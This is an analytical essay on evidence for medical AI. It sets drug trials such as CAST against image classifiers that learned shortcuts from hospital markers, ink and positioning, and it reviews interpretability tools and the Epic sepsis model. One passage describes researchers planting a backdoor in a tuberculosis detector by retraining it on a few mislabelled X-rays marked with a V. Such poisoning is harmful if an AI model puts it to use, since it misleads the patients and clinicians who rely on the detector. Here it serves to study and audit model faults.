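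Researchers at 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. All the patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first took one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine, so that doctors could find one that suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had started this phase, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers had randomised the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, giving some the drug and the others a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

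This design favoured the drugs, because it admitted only patients in whom they had already done what the theory required. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

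The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and caused roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The result surprised the trial's safety monitoring board, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, and the researchers stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. In the final count, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The researchers continued the trial with moricizine but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

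Individual doctors could hardly have noticed this harm. At these rates, a doctor treating 50 such patients would see about four deaths in ten months with the drugs and one or two without them, and would probably blame the patients' damaged hearts. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* reports that records of more than 3,000 earlier patients had shown no sign of the harm either. Even after the trial, the investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, but they knew enough to tell doctors not to give encainide or flecainide to patients like these.

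The philosopher Bennett Holman objects to using this episode to rank statistics above mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests had badly distorted the evidence. That distortion may well explain why so many doctors believed in the drugs, but a randomised trial still exposed the error, which reasoning from the heart's electrical system had supported.

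Statistics alone can also mislead. Howick describes a study that compared 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with 3,437 who did not and found lower death rates from every cause except cancer. Researchers also had a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen seemed to improve blood fats and reduce clotting. In 2002 a randomised trial suggested that the treatment was harmful, at least for women over 60. The earlier research had already shown that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones do not prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Like this early evidence for hormones, most accuracy figures for AI come from past records, and London's argument supports such figures much less than it supports a randomised trial.

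### Requiring a mechanism as well as a trial

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that to establish a cause, researchers need evidence both that it makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects the two. They think a correlation without a plausible mechanism is probably spurious, like the correlation between stork numbers and birth rates.

Supporters of the Russo–Williamson thesis cite two examples from history. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that antiseptic procedures reduced deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected the finding, arguably because there was not yet a germ theory to explain it. Doctors also did not fully accept that smoking causes lung cancer until researchers had established how.

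Howick draws the opposite conclusion from these cases, because many mothers and smokers would have lived longer if doctors had acted on the comparisons alone. Doctors have also accepted aspirin, general anaesthetics and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease without knowing how they worked. Even having both kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee that a treatment works. Doctors had a theory to support bloodletting, and many patients recovered after it.

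A harder case for Howick is a trial in which someone prayed for a randomly chosen half of 3,393 patients after they had all left hospital, some of them up to ten years earlier. Fevers and hospital stays had been shorter in the prayed-for half. Howick argues that the trial's own weaknesses are enough to reject this result, without relying on the objection that no mechanism lets a prayer change the past. Death rates were no better in the prayed-for half, the differences in fever and length of stay were tiny, and it is unclear whether the researcher had chosen those outcomes in advance.

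That may be enough for one odd trial, but mechanisms also help researchers decide which treatments to test. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* attributes the many disappointments with existing drugs during the pandemic partly to weak mechanistic evidence and partly to testing too many hypotheses. An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs in trials that detect 80% of the drugs that work but also give a positive result for 5% of those that do not. If they pick drugs almost at random and only 10 work, they will get about 8 true positives and 50 false ones, so only 14% of the positive results are true. If good mechanistic research means that 100 of the 1,000 work, the same trials will give 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% are true. London's second step can therefore be right about any single careful trial, even though medicine as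 a whole still depends on theories to choose which treatments to test.

Williamson told Howick that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, and that a randomised trial can itself provide this. Howick replied that the trial is then enough. On this weaker reading, a black-box network that improved patients' health in a good trial would also satisfy the thesis. A stricter reading would require a known link between the disease and whatever the network detects, such as the shadow that a tumour casts on an X-ray. A full account of the network's arithmetic would not supply that link, but researchers need some idea of what the network detects before they can look for it.

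Howick thinks mechanistic reasoning can sometimes be sufficient evidence on its own. A large goitre, or swollen thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, so it should help these patients breathe. Howick doubts that the later trial confirming this was ethically justified. Reasoning this reliable must cover every relevant mechanism without obvious gaps and allow for complexity and chance in how the body works. But in the goitre case, clinical studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrank goitres and was generally safe. Mechanistic reasoning supplied only the short last step from a smaller goitre to easier breathing.

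### How a model differs from a drug

London's third step is harder for a model than for a drug. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and the bodies that absorb it are broadly alike. A model is more exposed to distribution shift, which can occur even between two hospitals in the same city. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, quotes the objection that drug effects transfer to ordinary practice in a way that a model's accuracy does not. The example is an eye-disease model that surpassed experts during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

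This difference is one of degree, since drugs can also fail outside their trials. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, a 2013 paper by Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, gives the example of benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug that worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it widely. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Doctors also use mechanistic understanding to decide which stroke patients should get aspirin. Aspirin helps when a clot has blocked an artery in the brain and may do harm when an artery has burst, and a CT scan can show which has happened.

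Howick and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions. Laboratory findings often fail to hold in patients, and the same drug can have opposite effects in different people. Researchers also face what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new group of patients, they have to study it in those patients, and by then they may no longer need the original study. Steel believes that comparing only the stages most likely to differ avoids the circle, but Howick and colleagues are not convinced. Their two successes suggest a more modest use for mechanisms. Doctors could not have predicted how benoxaprofen would affect a particular 85-year-old from what they knew about the liver, but that knowledge gave them a reason to be careful before anyone had died.

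Researchers are still studying how lithium acts on the brain, but doctors know the dose, the main interactions and that the kidneys remove it, so they can anticipate when it might cause harm. They have fewer such warnings for a neural network, and may have no comparable list of what could cause errors in a black box. Mechanistic interpretability is the nearest equivalent to research on how a drug works, but a new version of the software may need new research.

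Blackman and Veerapen also quote a critic who calls the comparison with lithium inapt because doctors know which factors they weighed in prescribing it, and would hesitate if the trials had included few people of the patient's age or ethnic group. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can do the same with a black box by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. They attribute poor performance in new places to a fault in the model or its data. Openness about how developers built the model can reveal this fault, whereas an explanation of one output may sound sensible and still be wrong.

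This reply works well for age and ethnicity, provided that developers publish the figures, but less well for differences that nobody thought to record, such as the lighting in an eye clinic. Howick and colleagues describe a similar surprise outside hospitals. A programme that provided food and health care to young children and mothers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu reduced severe malnutrition, but a similar one in Bangladesh had little or no effect. The children's bodies presumably worked the same way in both places, but in Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law often ran the household, and other family members ate much of the food.

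### Doctors as black boxes

London adds that doctors are opaque themselves. They constantly adjust treatments for a patient's age, sex or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested, and an equally qualified doctor might decide differently. The bioethicist Hazem Zohny writes in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* that much of clinicians' judgement rests on tacit expertise and fast intuition that they find hard to explain. Patients accept this because they trust doctors' training and professional norms, and doctors will explain themselves when asked.

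Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that demanding full explanations from AI holds it to a higher standard than the people it would assist or replace. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they are often mistaken about what moved them and unknowingly invent plausible reasons afterwards. Even judges, who have to justify their rulings, cannot report how their brains weighed the evidence. Yet in 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, called it unacceptable to use AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions.

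People may fail to notice the double standard because they overestimate how well they understand one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones (reported in Young, 2022). People similarly overestimate how well they understand helicopters and flush toilets, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

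Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations from AI, but of the sort that people give each other. They borrow a third stance from Dennett, the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. For example, we can explain that Mary stayed at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without describing what her neurons were doing. The equivalent for an algorithm might be a list of the factors that most affected the result, or a statement of what would have changed it. Either could add to functional understanding. For high-stakes uses such as medical screening, they also recommend certification and regular performance checks, whether the decision-maker is a person or a machine.

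In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that humans are as opaque as AI systems but denies that this settles whether both should be held to the same standard. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the hidden part of human judgement is fairly stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Their hidden processes may therefore produce mistakes that no person would make.

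Hill's objection that people cannot anticipate an AI's errors is stronger in medicine than the complaint that AI cannot give reasons. Hospitals know from long experience how doctors go wrong when they are tired, rushed or new to the job, and they arrange supervision and second opinions accordingly. They have no such experience with a newly installed network. But Hill's comparison partly favours AI, because a fixed model will normally give the same answer to the same scan every time, which no radiologist can guarantee. Hill concedes that if people had watched one slowly changing kind of AI for a long time and found it as predictable as humans, there might be no relevant difference. In principle, then, a hospital could learn to anticipate an AI's errors without looking inside the system.

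### Accuracy in the hands of doctors

London assumes in his fourth step that a less accurate system is worse for patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, dispute this, arguing that an AI system affects patients only through what people do with its output. Doctors may ignore a system they do not understand, in which case its accuracy does not help patients.

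CAST is an uncomfortable parallel for London's argument. Suppressing extra beats was a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure because they expect it to go along with what patients care about. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very well but more than doubled the death rate. Diagnostic accuracy is also a surrogate, and Hatherley and colleagues noted in 2022 that evidence of benefit to patients was lacking even for the most accurate medical AI.

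One reason for the gap is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. According to Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common among users who are experts in the field, who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or who find it opaque. A hospital consultant using a black-box system can easily meet all three conditions.

An interpretable system could lead to more correct diagnoses than a more accurate black box if doctors followed it more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors on their own get 80% of diagnoses right, a black box gets 90% and an interpretable system gets 86%. If doctors adopt the black box's answer in 40% of cases and keep their own in the rest, they will be right 84% of the time (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 80). If they adopt the interpretable system's answer in 80% of cases, they will be right 84.8% of the time. This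 assumes that doctors can't tell when either system is right. They would do better than 84.8% if understanding the interpretable system helped them spot its mistakes, but worse if its reasoning made those mistakes more convincing.

The evidence that people make better use of interpretable systems was fairly thin when Hatherley and colleagues wrote. They cite an experiment by Michael Yeomans and others to show that algorithms need to be understood as well as accurate, but it was about predicting which jokes people would find funny. They also cite interviews in which some pathologists said that a system for pointing out suspicious areas did not have to be very accurate, since they would examine the areas themselves. The interviews show what some doctors want, which may not be what is best for patients or what patients want. In a study using citizens' juries, in which members of the public discuss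 a question before giving their views, participants were less inclined to put explanations before accuracy in health care than in other fields.

Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban black boxes, and London would accept a less accurate system if there were good reason to expect it to benefit patients overall. They disagree mostly about who has to provide the evidence. London puts the burden on anyone who would give up accuracy, while Hatherley and colleagues think it is often impossible to tell in advance which system will do more good, so the more accurate one should not be the default choice. The trials London asks for could show which of two particular systems does more good, if they test each one with the doctors who would use it.

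## Image classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues

London would let hospitals use a black box that has passed careful tests. Researchers usually test an image classifier by training it on most of a collection of images and measuring its AUC on the rest. Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups found that a classifier could do extremely well on this test without learning much about the disease.

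An X-ray usually shows a small metal letter that the technician placed near the edge to mark the left or right side. Hospitals use different letters, machines and software. If most of the sick patients in a collection come from one hospital, a classifier can learn to predict disease from anything peculiar to that hospital's images, rather than from signs of the disease itself.

### A pneumonia model that could recognise hospitals

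Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. That hospital's pneumonia labels also included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned the disease only as a possibility.

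The researchers trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested them on images they had held back and on the Indiana images, which they had not used for training. Then they repeated the experiment with samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, choosing the pneumonia rates themselves. These are some of the AUCs:

| Training images | New images from the same source | Indiana images |
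|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both hospitals | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, with pneumonia in 5% of patients at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, with pneumonia in 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Almost all of the improvement from training on both hospitals came from the network telling the two hospitals apart. Its AUC was 0.931 on both sets of images together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

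In these data, a program could predict pneumonia fairly well just by knowing which hospital an image came from. About 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia did. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, the chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH is 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1%, and the program ranks all of these pairs correctly. In another 25.2% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so the program has to guess and is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore about 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. When Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images, they got 0.861, which is higher than either single-hospital network achieved on its own hospital's images.

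A network could easily do the same. The team trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

The samples with chosen pneumonia rates provide the best evidence because they differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. Very unequal rates made it appear much better on images from the training hospitals, but it did worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

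The researchers also made heatmaps, a kind of saliency map, for the network that identified hospitals. The heatmaps highlighted the metal letter, but hiding it would not have solved the problem. The team divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Using a single hospital's images would not have fully solved the problem either. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

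In this case, researchers found the fault through external validation and its cause by changing the mix of training patients. They did not need to trace the calculations of the network, which has almost seven million parameters.

### COVID-19 models that relied on markers and positioning

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built networks to detect the disease from chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so the researchers often took the COVID-19 images from one source and the images of other patients from another.

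DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what they learned. The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 older images from NIH. The second combined 1,596 COVID-19 images with 96,270 others, all from the region around Valencia in Spain. The networks reached AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

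The researchers call this way of collecting data near worst-case confounding. Accuracy on data collected the same way cannot reveal a shortcut. Suppose that 100 test images show COVID-19 and all carry one hospital's marker, while 900 images without the disease all carry another's. A network that reads only the markers gets all 1,000 right, and so does a network that reads the lungs perfectly. Adding more images with the same pairing of marker and diagnosis would not distinguish the two networks. That would require an image of a COVID-19 patient with the other hospital's marker, or of a patient without the disease with the COVID-19 hospital's marker.

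The drop in accuracy did not show which cues the networks were using, so DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. They then trained other networks to redraw images of patients without COVID-19 to resemble those of patients with it, and vice versa. The images redrawn to resemble COVID-19 images had cloudier lungs, which are a real sign of the disease, but also different markers and edges.

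Finally, they edited images by hand. When they put the side marker from a COVID-19 image on an image without COVID-19, the network's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01. This raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs had not changed. Very few of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted probability. These edits are better evidence than the saliency maps because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect.

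DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation can miss shortcuts too. A network that has learned to recognise a patient's sex in one dataset can usually recognise it in another. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, this shortcut will still improve the network's accuracy. Some of the accuracy that remained in the other dataset may therefore also have come from shortcuts, although the experiments do not show how much.

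Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then do well on images from any hospital's archive and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Like the asthma pattern, this cue comes from ordinary medical practice and will be much the same almost everywhere.

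DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

A more carefully tested model had lower scores. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 in internal testing and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. With the same threshold for all the datasets, the model detected only about half of the COVID-19 cases. These results may reflect how well chest X-rays can reveal the disease more accurately than an AUC of 0.99 does.

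### Ink marks and planted cues

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In 2019, the dermatologist Julia Winkler and colleagues in Heidelberg tested whether ink affected how a commercial network classified 130 skin lesions, 23 of which were melanomas. The network classified 84% of the harmless moles as benign without ink, but only 46% with it. When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, the figure rose to 97%. The errors probably arose because ink had appeared more often around melanomas in the training images.

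A dermatologist who knows that ink on the skin can cause the network to misclassify a mole can avoid the problem by photographing the mole before marking it. This doesn't require knowing how the network works internally, but someone first had to think of testing the effect of ink.

A classifier can learn a shortcut from only a few images. *Generalization of Artificial Intelligence Models in Medical Imaging* (Gadepally, Gomella et al., 2022) describes an experiment on a tuberculosis detector that was more than 90% accurate. The experimenters retrained it with fewer than ten normal X-rays, each labelled as tuberculosis and marked with an upside-down V in the corner. The detector then diagnosed tuberculosis from the V alone. A heatmap clearly highlighted the V, though the experimenters already knew to look for it.

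### A signal that nobody could locate

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

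The researchers tried to find out how the networks did it:

- They predicted race from other information about the patients. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65.
- They removed the brightest parts of the images, to hide differences in bone density. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.
- They cut the images into nine pieces. Most pieces worked almost as well as the whole image.
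- They filtered the images until the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays. The networks still performed well.
- They covered the areas that saliency maps had highlighted. This lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67.

A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which suggests that disease may have mattered more than the other tests imply. The signal also seems weaker in some kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos, and that their predictions did not carry over well to another institution. Its authors think those networks relied on other characteristics that differed between the racial groups.

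Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, so they did not show that diagnostic networks use it as a shortcut. They worry that a diagnostic network could do so without anyone noticing. They cite earlier work in which chest X-ray networks wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men.

External validation does not reveal a signal that is present in every hospital, and neither altering the images nor making saliency maps located this one. Hospitals can still look for the harm it might cause. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking a model's performance separately by race, sex and age, much as Dr Reyes checked the pneumonia score against local deaths. This could show that a network misses more disease in Black patients, even if nobody finds out why.

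### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Explanations of a classifier's output work best when people already suspect a particular irrelevant cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when people do not. They deliberately trained defective networks, including one that judged children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands. In its training images, a hospital tag always accompanied children who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as defective only if adding the cue produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

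Saliency maps from the defective network usually highlighted the tag when an image contained it. But maps from networks that did not rely on the tag also tended to highlight it, and the maps did not reliably detect the blur. An auditor who examined only images without the tag would see no sign that the defective network relied on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge networks that identified dog breeds. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each network for use. Without an explanation, the median rating for a defective network was 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, each of three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, so they became more doubtful but did not reject the network. Among people who had been warned, only one method lowered the median to 2. That method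 measures how strongly a network depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it is little help with a cue that nobody has thought of.

These participants were not radiologists examining X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. This does not establish whether a saliency map helps a clinician with a particular patient.

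Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called shortcut detectives, that each respond to one kind of cue, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a diagnostic network could use the same cue. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Each detective detects only the kind of cue it was built for, so this method also depends on someone suspecting the right cue.

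### Newer imaging models

The networks that Zech and DeGrave studied are old, but newer ones can also lose accuracy in unfamiliar hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of several network designs on four large public collections of chest X-rays. The best networks had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94 on the collection they had trained on, but performed significantly worse on the others. The fall was larger on a measure that summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, with some networks losing as much as 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

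Shortcuts are one possible cause of these losses, but a disease may also be rarer in the other collections, which lowers positive predictive value, or the collections may label the same finding differently.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies published between 2022 and 2025, includes several models that lost little performance in new hospitals. A commercial system for detecting prostate cancer on MRI scans went from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.91, and a model for chest CT scans went from 0.91 to 0.90. A model that detects signs of multiple sclerosis in the brain reached 0.933 on outside data when its developers added artificially generated images to its training, but only 0.836 without them. Six studies are too few to show how common such results are. A small drop also doesn't rule out that a model relies on a cue, such as a chest tube,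 that is present in every hospital.

### Looking inside the network

Every method so far works better if someone guesses the cue in advance. Mechanistic interpretability might reduce the need to guess by listing what a network has learned, but this is difficult because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things.

Suppose that a metal letter on an X-ray adds 3 to the output of unit A and 1 to unit B, while fluid in the lungs adds 1 to A and 3 to B. An image with both gives 4 and 4, and neither number on its own reveals what is in the picture. Someone who knew the two patterns could work out that the image contains one letter and one patch of fluid. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find such patterns automatically. Researchers use it in four steps:

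1. They run many images through the original network and record the outputs of the units in one layer. For each image, this gives a list of numbers, h.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn h into a much longer list, z, and then to rebuild h from z. Training makes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zᵢ| as small as possible, where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second, whose strength the researchers set with λ, pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, so that only a few describe each image.
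3. They take each position in z, called a feature, and look at the images for which it is largest. If they all contain a metal letter, the researchers have probably found a feature for metal letters.
4. They set that feature to zero, feed the rebuilt list back into the original network and see whether the diagnosis changes. Without this step, they know only that the network detects the letter, and it may not use it for the diagnosis.

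Researchers have begun to apply the method to medical images. In 2024, Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder called SAE-Rad to break down a chest X-ray network into features, which a language model described and combined into radiology reports. The same year, Nhat Le and colleagues examined a network trained on microscope slides of tissue. They found features that closely tracked the numbers of particular immune cells, and the network's later layers were less affected by the type of scanner. That is reassuring because a network can learn to use the scanner type as a shortcut. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) reports that many features in a mammogram network matched the lumps and calcium deposits that doctors look for, but that irrelevant factors also influenced the network's decisions.

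These projects suggest the method can separate medical features from irrelevant ones in real networks. None revealed a fault as serious as those Zech and DeGrave found by studying models from the outside.

The method also has weaknesses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe features that never become active, duplicate one another, or change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. They also warn that partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence, and say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with failures that behavioural tests miss. An autoencoder may also produce thousands of features, as many as there were terms in Caruana's readmission model, and someone still has to recognise which are unrelated to the disease.

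### What developers, auditors and clinicians need to know

Many clinicians would leave this work to others. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about AI that adjusts brain stimulation. Nine saw little value in knowing technical details such as the type of algorithm, and only three expressed interest in formal explanation methods without being prompted. The clinicians cared more about safety, benefit to patients and whether the training data resembled their own patients. One thought that checking how the machine had reached its result was overrated for doctors but a different matter for engineers and developers.

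The imaging cases mostly support this division of labour. A clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot easily discover a shortcut. At Mount Sinai or NIH, the pneumonia network would have seemed to work well. Joseph Janizek, who led the COVID-19 study with DeGrave, told the Allen School that problems became clear only when people looked at many images. Developers can examine many images, edit them and retrain the network.

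Developers and auditors need to know which cues a model's outputs depend on. This is functional understanding, which Zech and DeGrave gained without tracing the networks' internal steps, but it goes far beyond knowing an AUC. Mechanistic understanding would help auditors most in finding cues that nobody had thought to test. So far, sparse autoencoders provide only part of the assurance that researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project wanted.

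Auditors also need medical knowledge. One clinician told Schopp and colleagues about an algorithm whose prediction depended on a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician realised that the hormone merely indicated a drug given only to very sick patients. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that clinicians help to design studies and identify possible shortcuts. They also want every hospital in a study to supply images both with and without the disease, and developers to audit a model before anyone uses it elsewhere.

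Clinicians then need the results of that work in a usable form. Gadepally and colleagues support a "Model Facts" label that would help clinicians decide whether an algorithm suits a particular scan. From such a label, a dermatologist could learn to photograph a mole before marking it, or a radiologist could learn that nobody has tested the model on portable X-rays. The label can list only known faults, and a hospital that buys new scanners after the audit may introduce another.

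## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and it is the leading cause of death among patients in American hospitals. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to miss. Many hospitals therefore use software that continually checks patients' records and raises an alert when the risk of sepsis looks high.

Hospitals could look up the formula behind the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, but the model performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. By contrast, Sepsis Watch, at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a deep neural network whose scores come without explanations. Its developers focused on testing it locally and working out how staff would use it.

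### A formula that hospitals could look up

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic Systems' electronic record software. The company built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

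In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the 38,455 stays they examined at their own hospital. The alert went off during 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly to just 183 of the 843, or one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

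An alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. At Michigan Medicine, Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports an AUC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

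In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains why the Michigan team found lower accuracy than Epic had. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal agencies and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic had measured how well the model recognised sepsis at about the time clinicians did, when they no longer needed an alert. Singh does not accuse the company of miscalculating.

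Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. It said Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and ward nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs.

If so, those hospitals had access to a good deal of mechanistic understanding, but nobody could have worked out from the formula that seven in eight alerts in Ann Arbor would be false. One clue was that the inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may only reflect that suspicion.

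Jenna Wiens, who led a later study of the model, suggests in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the health data behind the scores reflects clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reports that when the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model's accuracy was about 53%, barely better than guessing. Like the chest tube that can give away a collapsed lung on an X-ray, this cue will be present in nearly every hospital. A model that relies on it will be most accurate when clinicians already suspect sepsis and have the least need for an alert.

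### The second version

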